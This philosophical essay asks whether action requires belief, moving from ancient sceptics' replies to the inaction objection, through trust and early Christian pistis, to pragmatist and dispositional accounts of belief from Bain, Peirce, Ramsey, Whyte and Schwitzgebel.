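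A more practical difficulty is that people often have several impressions at once. A man who sees both a fire in his kitchen and his child at the window cannot act on both impressions at the same time. Arcesilaus seems to deal with this in his answer to the second version of the objection, where he says that a person who suspends judgement will guide his choices by the reasonable (*eulogon*). He argues that happiness comes through prudence, that prudence lies in right actions, and that a right action is one that, once done, has a reasonable justification. So a person who follows what is reasonable will act rightly and be happy. The Stoics' own example of a reasonable proposition was "I shall be alive tomorrow". A healthy man in a safe job has better grounds for thinking this true than false, although he might die in an accident overnight.

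Arcesilaus's two replies do not fit together well. If impulses arise immediately and without choice, a standard of reasonableness cannot guide actions, though perhaps it can be used to judge them afterwards. As Pineda-Pérez notes, several scholars conclude that Arcesilaus was showing the Stoics that they could already explain action without assent and justify it without certainty, rather than offering a theory of his own.

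### Carneades and the coil in the dark

Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, gave the sceptic a more active role. He distinguished whether an impression matches its object, which makes it true or false, from how it strikes the person who has it. An impression that appears true to her is "persuasive" (*pithanon*, from the same family of words as *pistis*), though it may be false. The sceptic can check an impression against its object only through other impressions, but she can tell which ones persuade her.

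She can also test her impressions. In a small matter, or when she has no time, she relies on an impression that is merely persuasive. In a more important matter, she also requires that no surrounding impression conflict with it. If a man across the square looks like Socrates, for example, his build, cloak and companions should also fit Socrates. Where her happiness is at stake, she examines the impression and those around it in detail, and relies on it only if it remains persuasive. Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic who describes the method, illustrates it with a coiled object in a dark room that might be a rope or a snake. In the encyclopedia's version, a man looking for a rope sees what appears to be one, then looks at it closely and pokes it with a stick before picking it up.

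Carneades says that the man who picks it up has "approved" the impression without assenting to it. Assenting would commit him to its truth, while approving means going along with it because it is persuasive and nothing counts against it. This resembles what modern philosophers call acceptance, or treating a proposition as true for the purposes of a task.

Which premise Carneades denies depends on what approval is, and his followers disagreed about that. Clitomachus thought that approval involved no belief. On that reading, Carneades denies the first premise if approval is not assent, and the second if it is a kind of assent that falls short of belief. Carneades sometimes describes approval as a kind of assent, which gives some support to the second option. Philo and Metrodorus thought that Carneades allowed the sceptic to have some beliefs. In that case he denies the third premise, and his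 sceptic can act because he is less sceptical than the Stoics supposed.

The man's use of the stick seems at first to support Clitomachus. When he prods the coil, he has not yet settled whether it is a rope or a snake, so a belief about which it is cannot be guiding his action. A Stoic could reply that he still believes it might be a snake, and that a snake would move if he poked it. Carneades would have to say that these, too, are only persuasive impressions.

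### Sextus and the guidance of everyday life

Sextus belonged to the Pyrrhonists, who took their name from Pyrrho of Elis. By setting opposing appearances and arguments against each other, they tried to reach a point where neither side seemed any stronger, and then suspended judgement. According to the stories about him, Pyrrho took this so far that his friends had to pull him out of the way of wagons. Sextus wanted no such life. He writes that the sceptic follows appearances and lives by everyday practice "without holding opinions", because nobody can be completely inactive. This practice guides him in four ways:

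- Nature has made him able to perceive and think.
- Feelings compel him, so that hunger leads him to food and thirst to drink.
- Laws and customs lead him to accept, for everyday purposes, that piety is good and impiety bad.
- Teachers have trained him in some skill or profession, which he practises.

*Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs* (Grgić, 2016) discusses how this applies to the hardest case the sceptics' opponents could find. A tyrant orders a sceptic to do something unspeakable, such as killing his parents, on pain of torture. The opponents say that whether the sceptic obeys or refuses, he has chosen one thing over another, so he must believe that one of them is worse. Sextus replies that the sceptic will perhaps choose by his ancestral laws and customs, and that he will suffer less than other people would because he does not add to his suffering the opinion that it is bad by nature.

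Sextus does not deny outright that action needs assent. He says that the sceptic assents to the feelings that an impression forces on him, so when he is hot, he would not say that he thinks he isn't hot. Sextus appears to deny that all assent involves belief, since the sceptic can go along with an appearance of heat without holding any view about what heat is really like or whether it is bad.

The fourfold guidance does not tell the sceptic what to do when his appearances conflict. Grgić imagines a hungry man with a sandwich in front of him on a day when the law of his community forbids eating. Sextus's list of everyday guides includes both hunger and law but does not rank them. Grgić thinks the list was never meant to settle conflicts and only describes what people, including the sceptic, ordinarily do. If so, Sextus has explained why the sceptic acts at all, but has said very little about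 why he eats the sandwich or leaves it.

### Whether following an appearance is already believing

All three replies depend on the claim that a person can go along with an impression without believing it. Myles Burnyeat and Michael Frede disagreed about whether Sextus's sceptic manages this. Burnyeat put the question in the title of a 1980 paper, "Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the idea that even simple actions, like eating or leaving a room without hitting the wall, may involve beliefs. Grgić adds that Burnyeat saw no sign that any ancient sceptics kept their philosophy separate from ordinary life. If that is right, a sceptic who suspends judgement about everything cannot exempt everyday matters, such as where the door is.

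Frede thought that the sceptic has many ordinary beliefs. His example, which Grgić quotes, is someone who comes into a house and is asked whether it is still raining. He says yes without hesitation, and we take him to believe that it is. Frede sees no reason why a sceptic would not give the same answer and mean the same thing. The sceptic lacks only the philosopher's kind of belief, which claims insight into the true nature of things. On this reading, the sceptic can act because he has beliefs, so the inaction objection does not apply to him.

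Frede's reading makes the sceptic's life easy to understand, but it is harder to reconcile with Frede's own concession that the sceptic does not believe that it is "really" still raining. A man in the street who says that it is raining would be puzzled by the suggestion that he might not think it really is. If the sceptic means the same thing as the man in the street, he has an ordinary belief that it is raining, but if "really" marks something he withholds, his answer is not quite the ordinary one.

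Gail Fine and Casey Perin suggest that the sceptic's beliefs are about how things appear to him. He believes that it seems to him to be raining, and suspends judgement about whether it is. This fits what Sextus says about feeling hot, but it does not explain why the sceptic would take an umbrella, since a person with no view about whether it is raining has no obvious reason to carry one.

Grgić thinks Sextus declines to say whether the sceptic acts on beliefs. On this account, "belief" is a theorist's term, and the sceptic can explain what he did by saying that he was hungry or that the law required it. This may well be the most faithful reading of Sextus, and it keeps him from contradicting himself. But we can still ask whether the state that moved the sceptic was a belief, just as a doctor can ask whether a man has a fever even if the man doesn't use the word.

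Aristotle's painting offers one approach to that question. A sceptic who sees a painted lion stays where he is, but steps aside when he sees a wagon coming towards him. Both are appearances, so some difference between them must explain why only the wagon moves him. Frede can say that the sceptic takes the wagon, but not the lion, to be there. Carneades can say that the wagon is persuasive, whereas the frame and the wall around the lion count against it. Carneades' answer is the best developed of the ancient ones, but it brings approval very close to belief. After all three tests, the man in the dark room picks up the rope as readily as a Stoic would. The two differ only when asked whether it is true that the thing is a rope. The Stoic will say that it is, while the sceptic will say that it appears so.

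If this difference is too small to matter, the sceptic believes it is a rope, because he is ready to treat it as one in everything he does. This view defines belief by its role in action. If the difference does matter, the sceptic has no belief, because he never takes the impression to be true. Something less than belief is then enough to guide a person's actions, so guiding action cannot be what distinguishes belief from other states. Anyone who still holds that beliefs exist to guide action would have to explain what a belief does for a person that a persuasive impression does not.

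## Trusting a person and believing a claim

Carneades' sceptic picks up the coil in the dark without committing himself to the view that it is a rope. People often rely on each other in a similar way. A woman can leave her keys with a neighbour and plan her week away on the basis that he will feed the cat, though she is far from sure he will remember.

To trust someone or something is, roughly, to rely on it in some role, as Arion relied on his Corinthian crew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a woman who trusts her neighbour to feed the cat must rely on him to be able and willing to do it, and accept that he could let her down. If she phones him every evening and puts a camera over the food bowl, she still relies on him, but she trusts him less. The encyclopedia also cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something to happen means planning on it, which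 a person can do while doubting that it will happen.

Trusting someone is also different from predicting what he will do. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a teacher who notices that a colleague passes his door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as a signal to go to class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint, whereas he would feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and then forgotten. Annette Baier, who began the modern philosophical discussion of trust, used the possibility of betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

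Some philosophers think that trusting people is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low. The confidence trickster is a problem for this view because he relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust her. Most philosophers therefore add something to reliance, though they disagree about what. Baier added an expectation of goodwill, but Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism. Katherine Hawley says that we trust someone when we believe he has made a commitment and rely on him to keep it.

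### Believing that, believing someone and believing in

A hiker can believe that a bridge is sound, believe the ranger who tells her so, and believe in the ranger. If she has inspected the bridge herself, she can believe it is sound without taking anyone's word for it. If she takes the ranger's word, she believes him and, on Moss's account of the Greek verb, trusts him as an informant. Gordon Worley's post on *doxa*, *epistēmē* and *gnosis* uses *doxa* for what people take on others' word, which is close to what Moss calls *pistis*.

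Believing in the ranger involves more than believing what he says. In *Markan Faith*, the philosopher Daniel Howard-Snyder (2016) says he has faith in his seventeen-year-old sons as students but not as gardeners. He relies on them to study, but not to water the garden while he is away. He might have faith that Chloe, a one-year-old, will flourish, but that isn't faith in Chloe, because he doesn't rely on her for anything.

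These attitudes can go wrong in different ways. If the ranger is making it up, the hiker is wrong to believe him, even if the bridge is sound and her belief about it is true. Believing in a project is harder to assess. A woman who believes in a plan for a village library probably believes that people will use it, and she may be mistaken. But she also wants the library and has decided to work for it, and neither the wish nor the decision can be true or false.

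### Pistis in the first churches

Early Christians used *pistis* and related words constantly, and English translators usually write "faith" for the noun and "believe" for the verb. *Introduction to Roman Faith and Christian Faith* summarises the historian Teresa Morgan's 2015 book on what these words meant. She surveyed sources from about 100 BC to AD 200 and found that *pistis*, like the Latin *fides*, centred on trust, trustworthiness and faithfulness. She also argues that people seeking converts do not immediately give a common word a meaning that nobody else will understand, so the first Christians probably meant by *pistis* roughly what their neighbours did.

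Those neighbours generally trusted their own senses, their families and experts. They trusted friends less than they would have liked, and emperors hardly at all. Two people who struggled to trust each other could swear an oath or draw up a credit agreement, and trust that instead. The neighbours also found it easier to trust the gods than to defend particular claims about them.

Morgan accepts that the first Christians had beliefs. In the early 50s, Paul reminded the Corinthians of what he had taught them, including that Christ died for their sins and rose on the third day. But in *Two Aspects of Early Christian Faith*, Morgan argues that believing such things did not make a person a Christian. Almost everyone in the Roman Empire believed in a vast number of gods, but nobody worshipped them all. A convert also had to put his trust in God and Christ. Morgan adds that early Christians used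 *hoi pisteuontes* and *hoi pistoi* interchangeably as names for themselves. Only the first could mean "those who believe", so she translates both as "the faithful".

Belief became more important partly because the apostles died. Paul's converts could trust a man who said he had encountered Christ himself, but later Christians had only the apostles' words. In the Letter to Titus, which Morgan thinks someone else wrote under Paul's name, the author wants community elders to hold fast to the "trustworthy word". Trusting a word is closer to believing a claim than trusting a person is.

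Arguments had a similar effect. Critics accused Christians of telling converts to believe rather than think, and educated Christians replied in the language of Greek philosophy. Athenagoras, in a plea to the emperor in 176–7, wrote that Christians had "rightly believed" that there is one God. Morgan traces this phrase to the passage in the *Republic* where Plato says the flute-maker has correct *pistis*. Christians also argued among themselves. Tertullian told his opponent Marcion that he was not a Christian, because he did not believe the things that make people Christians.

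Creeds probably developed from the questions put to people at baptism. Morgan compares these to the questions Roman officials asked a people placing themselves under Rome's protection. A convert who answered "*pisteuō*" was at least pledging loyalty. In 325, however, the Council of Nicaea agreed on the first creed to include statements written specifically to express doctrinal truths. Churches used it to baptise new members and to check that existing ones held the right beliefs.

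Drawing on this history, Harrison (2024) suggests in *Languages of Belief* that first-century Jews, Christians and pagans had no conception of belief in the modern sense of assenting to propositions. He compares them to the Mi'kmaq of Nova Scotia, because a French missionary could find no word for "I believe" in their language. But the Mi'kmaq, like Sextus's sceptic, could have had beliefs without calling them that.

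Fischer (2025) accepts in *Faith and Trust* that trust was central to *pistis*, but complains that Morgan and the writers who draw on her say too little about what trust is. This gap matters to the question of whether faith requires belief. If faith is trust, the answer depends on whether a person can trust someone without believing that he will do what he is trusted to do.

### Faith while in doubt

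Howard-Snyder thinks that a person can have faith that something is so without believing it. He draws support from the Gospel of Mark, arguing that faith there consists largely of resilience. Mark links faith with persistence in three stories. Blind Bartimaeus calls out to Jesus, and when the crowd tells him to be quiet, he shouts louder. Four men who cannot get their paralysed friend through a crowded doorway dig through the roof. A woman who has bled for twelve years and spent all her money on doctors pushes through a crowd to touch Jesus's cloak.

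The father of a possessed boy asks Jesus to help if he can, and then cries, "I believe; help my unbelief!" Howard-Snyder takes him to have faith and serious doubt at the same time.

Howard-Snyder thinks that some states of mind rule out faith. The father could not have faith that Jesus would heal his son if he disbelieved it or did not want it to happen. He needs some positive attitude, such as hope, or the belief that a cure is fairly likely. Howard-Snyder grants that the people who came to Jesus believed that he *could* heal, and denies only that they had to believe that he *would* heal in their case.

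He then explains how someone could act without that belief. A foreign woman begs Jesus to heal her daughter, and Howard-Snyder assigns illustrative values to the possible outcomes:

| | Jesus heals | Jesus does not heal |
|---|---|---|
| She asks | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| She does not ask | 99,000 | 0 |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If she puts the chance that he will heal at 0.1, the expected value is 10,900 for asking and 9,900 for not asking. If she puts it at 0.99, the figures are 99,010 and 98,010. Asking is better in both cases, so we cannot tell from her asking whether she believes that he will heal her daughter or merely hopes so.

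These numbers are too favorable to asking, because asking is worth 1,000 more whether or not Jesus heals. She should therefore ask even if she is certain that he will refuse. The calculation also leaves out her reason for asking, which is that it might change what he does. A more realistic version still supports Howard-Snyder. Suppose that a cure is worth 100,000, the humiliation of asking is worth minus 1,000, and asking raises the chance of a cure from zero to one in ten. Asking then has an expected value 9,000 higher than not asking, so it makes sense even though she expects him to refuse.

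Howard-Snyder's reading of the stories is less secure. He says it would be uncharitable to think that Jairus, whose daughter looks dead, believes that Jesus will heal her, because there is too much evidence against it. But Jairus was with Jesus when the bleeding woman recovered, so the belief might not have seemed foolish to him. Elsewhere, Jesus promises that a mountain will move for anyone who does not doubt in his heart but believes. Howard-Snyder suggests that the verb translated "doubt" may mean having a divided heart, partly because the chapter has parallels with the book of Hosea. This is possible, but his reading of the passage then depends heavily on one disputed translation.

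In a reply to Howard-Snyder and other critics, Morgan is more cautious. She thinks New Testament writers did not use *pistis* precisely enough for us to tell whether it included belief. She sees no way to decide whether the father's cry means that he hopes Jesus can help and wants to believe it, or that he already believes it and wants to trust Jesus.

Morgan has a better argument that faith did not always require *correct* beliefs. The bleeding woman shows no sign of recognising Jesus as the Messiah, yet he tells her that her faith has saved her. Morgan also discusses Matthew's story of Peter, who walks on water until he gets frightened and starts to sink. Jesus asks him why he doubted and says he has "little faith". Matthew seems to think that a person can doubt and still have some faith.

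Howard-Snyder asked what the early churches would have thought of Mother Teresa, who had religious doubts. Morgan answers that Paul might have rebuked her for lacking faith, while a gospel writer might have presented her as a model of it. She concludes that belief was not central to *pistis* in the New Testament and may not always have been essential to it. The texts support this conclusion better than the stronger claim that Mark's characters lacked belief.

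### A teenager and a rope

Modern cases do not depend on translation. In one example, a mother goes away for the weekend and leaves her sixteen-year-old daughter in charge of the house. She thinks her daughter may well abuse her trust, but hopes that being trusted will eventually make the girl more trustworthy. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the example from Victoria McGeer.

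The mother believes there might be a party, and that teenagers tend to become more responsible when their parents trust them. She relies on her daughter to look after the house. If sixty people turn up on Saturday night, her reliance on her daughter will have failed, but she was right that there might be a party. Her belief about teenagers could be false, but one bad weekend would not show this, because the change she hopes for would take years. The encyclopedia suggests she would probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed.

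It is less clear whether the mother must also believe that her daughter will behave. McLeod (2020) says in *Notes to Trust* that if people cannot trust at will, the mother needs some evidence that her daughter will be trustworthy, though a small amount might be enough. William James wrote about beliefs that help to make themselves true. The mother's trust might similarly help to make her daughter behave, even if the mother does not believe that she will. It might stop having this effect if the daughter found out that her mother had asked a neighbour to watch the house.

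Suppose that a climber has to get off a ledge before dark, and her only rope is old and worn. She doubts that it will hold, but she believes that it has some chance of holding and that using it is her best option, so she puts her weight on it and relies on it to hold. If it snaps, her reliance has failed, but she may have judged the odds correctly. She made an error if she misjudged how worn the rope was or missed a safer way down.

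A mother can trust her daughter, and a climber can trust a rope, without believing that things will turn out well. But the daughter may behave better because her mother trusts her, which gives the mother a reason to trust her that does not depend on the daughter already being trustworthy. The climber's confidence does not make the rope stronger, so she should be only as confident in it as its condition warrants.

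### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen would say that the climber relies on the rope but doesn't trust it. He compares walking on ordinary ground with crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes. In the field he examines the ground before each step, and he doesn't yet trust it even when he puts his weight on it. On ordinary ground he thinks about other things. To trust something, in this sense, is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Trust is a general disposition not to question, so a person who trusts her rope can still occasionally doubt it.

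By this standard, the mother who worries all weekend does not trust her daughter either. This need not contradict McGeer, because Nguyen describes one form of trust and allows for others.

Nguyen disagrees with Baier, who held that people can rely on objects but not trust them. He points out that climbers speak of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors of no longer trusting the ground. He thinks people can feel betrayed by an object, much as they feel betrayed by their own shaking hands, because they had come to treat it as part of themselves. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues that people really do trust objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further, arguing that people need a basic trust in others, in their senses and in their surroundings before they can form any justified beliefs.

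A person can believe that something is reliable without trusting it in Nguyen's sense. A climber who has just inspected a new rope may be convinced it is sound and still keep glancing up at the knot. Her belief and her behaviour do not quite match, which is a problem for the view that believing a rope is sound is the same as being ready to rely on it without hesitation.

Nguyen argues that people need unquestioning trust because they have limited time and attention. He trusts his online calendar, for example, and goes to the events it lists without checking them. If he checked every entry, the calendar would be of little use. But if someone has listed the wrong room, he will go there without questioning it. The Prindle Institute adds, in its introduction to an interview with him, that people do not recognise how vulnerable this trust makes them. A climber who trusts her rope may not notice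 frayed strands until it breaks, because she isn't looking for them as a doubtful climber would.

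## Belief as readiness to act

The view that belief is a readiness to act goes back to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who defined belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". The climber who keeps glancing at her knot is a problem for this view.

Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, explains why the definition was once new. David Hume had described a belief as an especially vivid idea, and some nineteenth-century writers still described it as a feeling of conviction. On either view, a person believes something only while it is on her mind. Bain instead connected belief with the will and with bodily movement. A person can be prepared to cross a bridge even while she is asleep, so on his account she can believe that the bridge is sound without thinking or feeling anything about it.

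The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce heard about Bain's definition of belief at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group, and later wrote that pragmatism was "scarce more than a corollary" of it. Peirce understood pragmatism as a method of explaining an idea by the effects one would expect if it applied. For example, to call something hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Bain had already explained belief in much the same way, by what it prepares people to do.

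### Doubt, habit and inquiry

Peirce developed the definition in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), where he compares belief with doubt. He says that the Assassins, followers of the Old Man of the Mountain, rushed to their deaths at his command because they believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness, and that they would not have done so if they had doubted it. A belief is a habit that disposes a person to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, rather than at once. Doubt has no such effect. It is an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and Peirce calls this struggle inquiry.

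Not every habit is a belief. Peirce later gave the example of a man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first. When he imagines getting dressed, he probably doesn't picture which leg goes first. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one breaking out beside him, he will also imagine jumping back. What he works out in imagination will then affect what he does in a real fire.

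Peirce argues that inquiry begins with a real doubt, and that writing down a question is not enough to produce one. Inquiry ends when the doubt ends, so he concludes that its only object is to settle opinion. He holds that people are entirely satisfied once they have a firm belief, whether or not it is true, though they may suppose that they want a *true* opinion.

If all we want is a settled opinion, truth seems not to matter, because we could pick any answer and keep repeating it to ourselves. Peirce calls this the method of tenacity, and remembers a friend begging him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. He thinks the method fails because people live among others who disagree with them. Sooner or later it occurs to them that their neighbours' opinions may be as good as their own, and they start to doubt again.

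A state can try to prevent this by teaching everyone the same doctrine and punishing dissent, which Peirce calls the method of authority. Philosophers can try to believe whatever seems agreeable to reason, but this is a matter of taste, and they go on disagreeing. Peirce concludes that only the method of science can succeed in the long run, because it lets "some external permanency", something our thinking does not affect, determine what people believe. If two villagers disagree about whether a bridge is sound, they can load it with sacks of grain and see whether it holds. The result does not depend on what either of them thinks, so they have a chance of reaching the same opinion and keeping it.

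Peirce therefore arrives at truth by asking what it takes to stop doubting. His argument depends on the psychological claim that disagreement eventually unsettles people, which is truer of some people than others. Peirce admits that he sees no objection to a man keeping everything that might change his mind out of sight, if he can do so for his whole life. Someone who thinks this man has gone wrong simply because his beliefs are false needs a different argument.

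By 1898 Peirce had separated science from belief more sharply. He wrote that full belief is willingness to act on a proposition "in vital crises", and that pure science has nothing to do with action. On this view, scientists only add propositions to a provisional list of premises. It is hard to see how science could be a method of fixing belief, unless it fixes the beliefs of people outside the laboratory.

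### Ramsey's chicken

In 1904 Peirce described belief as a habit of acting in ways that will produce desired results only if the proposition is true. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey used a similar connection to explain what a belief is *about*. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, he discusses a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and now avoids eating it. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. But it cannot say so, and presumably has no word for poison, so something else must make this the right description. Engel sets out the chicken's choice in a table:

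| | The caterpillar is poisonous | The caterpillar is edible |
|---|---|---|
| The chicken eats it | upset stomach | good dinner |
| The chicken refrains | no upset stomach | missed dinner |

Refraining from eating the caterpillar is better if it is poisonous and worse if it is edible. Ramsey proposes that this is why the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. More generally, we might call a set of actions a belief that *p* if they are useful if and only if *p* holds, and that belief is true if *p*.

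For Ramsey, to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is only to say that he was murdered. Ramsey appeals to the usefulness of the chicken's behaviour to identify which proposition it believes, but whether that proposition is true depends on whether the caterpillars are poisonous. He does not define truth as usefulness, though some of William James's remarks come close to doing so.

We cannot tell what the chicken believes from one occasion. Suppose a hawk is circling over the cabbages where the caterpillars live. Staying away is then useful even if the caterpillars are delicious, but the chicken may know nothing about the hawk. We would need to observe the chicken on many occasions, with and without hawks. Even then, we might not be able to tell from its behaviour whether it believes that the caterpillars are poisonous or that they are bad for chickens. This is perhaps a reasonable result,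 since a chicken probably does not distinguish between the two.

Ramsey only suggested that the pragmatist view might be right for beliefs of this kind. He preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words, which he thought consisted of words accompanied by a feeling of belief. But he thought these beliefs, too, matter because of their causes and effects, and he noted that no single action always follows from a given belief.

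### Whyte's formula and the bridge

J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's suggestion into a general theory in a 1990 paper called "Success Semantics". His proposal is roughly this:

> The truth condition of a belief *B* is the condition *p* such that, for any desire *D*, if *B* and *D* together cause an action, *p* guarantees that the action fulfils *D*.

The condition *p* should include only what the guarantee requires. Otherwise "the bridge is sound and it is Tuesday" would qualify just as "the bridge is sound" does.

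Suppose a walker has a belief whose content we do not yet know. It leads her to cross a bridge when she wants to get home, to set up a tripod halfway across when she wants a photograph of the stream, and to send two men over with a wardrobe when she wants it on the far bank. Each action will get her what she wants if the bridge can bear the weight. That condition is common to all three, so her belief is that the bridge is sound.

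The phrase "any desire" matters because it includes desires the believer does not have. The nervous walker who believed that her bridge would hold a lorry got across safely, although it would hold only three people. Her belief is still false on Whyte's formula, because if she had wanted to get a lorry across, the same belief would have led her to drive it onto the bridge, which would have collapsed. So even a theory that starts from successful action can distinguish a true belief from a false one that happens to help.

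However, the formula seems to be circular. It explains what a belief represents by the fulfilment of desires, but whether the walker's desire is fulfilled depends on what she wants. A theory meant to explain how mental states can be about things cannot simply assume that desires are about things.

Whyte replied that we can identify some basic desires without knowing what any belief is about. Suppose a thirsty animal drinks. Its desire goes away, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever led it to the water. These two effects indicate that the desire was for water. We can then work out the truth conditions of the beliefs that guide the animal when it is thirsty by asking what would guarantee that it gets a drink. We can use those beliefs to interpret its other desires by asking what its actions would achieve if the beliefs were true.

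Jake Chandler objects that the middle step is not enough, because a belief's truth condition has to guarantee success with every desire the belief could combine with, not only the basic ones. For example, a thirsty walker needs a bridge to hold for a minute. Whether she believes it will hold for a minute or twenty years matters only if she has another desire, such as leaving her grandchildren a way across the stream. But we cannot interpret that desire until we know what she believes.

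Another option is to accept that neither beliefs nor desires come first and to interpret them together, as one solves two equations with two unknowns. This also deals with the walker's other beliefs, which must also be true for her to succeed. But more than one solution may fit. A woman who steps onto a bridge may believe that it is sound and want to cross, or believe that it is rotten and want to fall into the water. Watching her for longer will rule out many such pairs, but nobody has shown that it must leave only one.

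We naturally say that the walker got across the bridge *because* her belief was true. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out that success semantics reverses this explanation, since it explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions. Whyte's supporters could answer that she got across because the bridge was sound, which we can say without using the word "true".

The theory applies most easily to full beliefs. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes Ida, who is only half confident of a proposition *p*. She accepts a free bet that pays $500 if *p* is false. Her action succeeds if *p* is false, even though she half-believes *p*. Ramsey had a separate method for measuring confidence, which uses bets, and Engel thinks Ramsey meant his principle about success only for full beliefs.

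### One belief, opposite actions

In 1932 Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, wrote that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act as if *p* were true. But people with the same belief can do opposite things, so there is no single way of acting as if *p* were true. In an example Engel takes from Gilbert Ryle, a man who believes that the ice on a lake is thin keeps off it and warns children away. But if he wants his worst enemy dead, he may advise him to walk across.

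Whyte's formula allows for this because it includes desires. Engel similarly revises Braithwaite's definition to say that a believer is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if *p* were true, and that her belief causes and results from other mental states. The drawback is that we cannot define one belief by itself, because what it leads a person to do depends on everything else she wants and believes.

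Hunter argues in *The Nature of Believing* that believing something changes a person's reasons for using the abilities and dispositions she already has, without giving her any new disposition. A man who learns that the ice is thin could already walk, shout and give bad advice, and now he has a reason to do one of these things rather than another. This account fits the example well, but a dispositionalist can answer that a man who would shout today, and would not have yesterday, has acquired a disposition in the ordinary sense of the word.

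### Believers who cannot act

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are imaginary creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act. One of them might see dark clouds and expect rain. If it really believes that rain is coming, belief cannot be a readiness to act.

A dispositionalist might say that a creature that was never able to act can still have a belief, because it would run for shelter if it had legs. This reply works better for a paralysed man, who has lost an ability and would use it again if he could. It is harder to say what the creature would do with a different body, and strange to think that its present belief depends on the answer.

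Engel replies that a belief can have effects within the mind. He accepts that there could be a belief without any disposition to act, but finds it incredible that a belief could neither result from nor cause any of the believer's other mental states. The Weather Watcher that sees clouds and expects rain presumably meets this condition, since it will be surprised if the sun comes out. But Engel's reply makes a large concession to Strawson, because it keeps the idea that we should define belief by its causes and effects but gives up Bain's claim that the effects have to include a readiness to act.

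### Saying one thing and doing another

In *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers someone who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent but in daily life tends to treat women as less intelligent, and is quicker to call a man brilliant. On the view he calls intellectualism, sincerely endorsing a claim is roughly enough for believing it, so this person believes that women and men are equally intelligent. On his own "pragmatic" approach, belief depends on how people live, so this person does not "really or fully" have that belief.

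Schwitzgebel argues that we care about people's beliefs mostly because we care how they will act. He thinks philosophers should reserve a term as central as "belief" for what matters most. He also objects that intellectualism makes us too comfortable with ourselves. For example, it lets parents feel good about believing that their children's happiness matters more than their grades, without noticing that they ask mostly about grades.

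These are arguments about how we ought to use the word "belief", and someone with different interests could use them to support a different meaning. A pollster or a lawyer taking a statement may care mainly about what a person will sincerely affirm. One reader of the post suggested that people mean different things by "belief" in different contexts. Schwitzgebel was sympathetic, but said that practical considerations should usually decide which meaning to prefer. He compared the question to whether we should call a man courageous if he is brave in battle and timid elsewhere, and said that in the middle of a battle it is fine just to call him courageous.

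Schwitzgebel also allows for weakness of will. A person who thinks she should stop doing something, but rarely manages to stop, may still believe that she should. Her belief then shows in her guilt, her plans to avoid temptation and her requests to friends for help. But if she only ever says that she should stop, he would not count this as belief.

His approach is most convincing for beliefs that affect many parts of life, such as a belief about who is intelligent. It is less convincing for the climber and her knot. She may keep glancing at the knot for years, yet she climbs on the rope, lends it to friends and has no reason to doubt it. We would probably say that she believes it is sound but is still nervous.

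Tamar Gendler calls what makes the climber glance at the knot an "alief", a habitual or innate tendency to respond to how things appear. *Aiming at Truth* (Glüer and Wikforss, 2013) discusses her example of a man who is completely convinced that a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon is safe, but trembles and cannot walk out onto it. In experiments by Paul Rozin, people watched sugar from one box go into two bottles, then labelled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were reluctant to eat from the bottle labelled "sodium cyanide". Even a label saying "not sodium cyanide" put people off, though less strongly.

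Glüer and Wikforss doubt that aliefs are always a separate kind of state. If the man backs away from the bridge on purpose, because something in his mind represents it as dangerous, that state looks a lot like an irrational belief. If he backs away only by reflex, that isn't really an action we need to explain by what he takes to be true. Either way, we cannot tell what he believes from his behaviour alone.

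### Accepting what one does not believe

Defining belief as readiness to act also has the opposite problem, because people often act on propositions they do not believe. Suppose a lawyer thinks her client probably committed a burglary. For the purposes of the trial, she still treats his innocence as true. She looks for witnesses who saw him elsewhere and asks the jury who else had a key. Philosophers including L. J. Cohen and Michael Bratman call this attitude acceptance.

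In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Van Leeuwen says Bratman thinks people can accept a claim for several reasons. One is that a mistake in one direction would be worse than a mistake in the other. For example, a builder who suspects he will get good prices on materials may still budget as if he won't. People also accept claims to keep their plans simple, as when someone plans an afternoon on the assumption that a bookshop has a certain book, without knowing whether it does.

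Acceptance depends on context in a way that belief does not. The builder does not repeat his pessimistic forecast over dinner, and the lawyer may decide not to lend her client her car. She can draw on her beliefs about him in any decision, but she relies on what she accepts only in her work on the case. The approval Carneades described has no such limit, because his sceptic relies on persuasive impressions in everything he does.

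### Imagining as a motive

David Velleman thinks that imagination can move people to act in the same way as belief. His main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant and treats a chair as a pail of water. On his account, the child imagines that there is a pail of water here, wishes for a drink and moves towards the chair, just as someone with a real belief and desire would. Another explanation is that the child wants to behave like an elephant and has beliefs about how elephants behave, but Velleman finds this too calculating for a child at play. He concludes that we cannot tell belief from imagination by the actions they lead to, and that belief must differ in aiming at truth.

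Imagination often fails to produce action. Velleman explains that people who imagine something usually also have beliefs that keep them from acting on it, such as the belief that the imagined pail is really a chair, and that adults have learned not to act on what they imagine.

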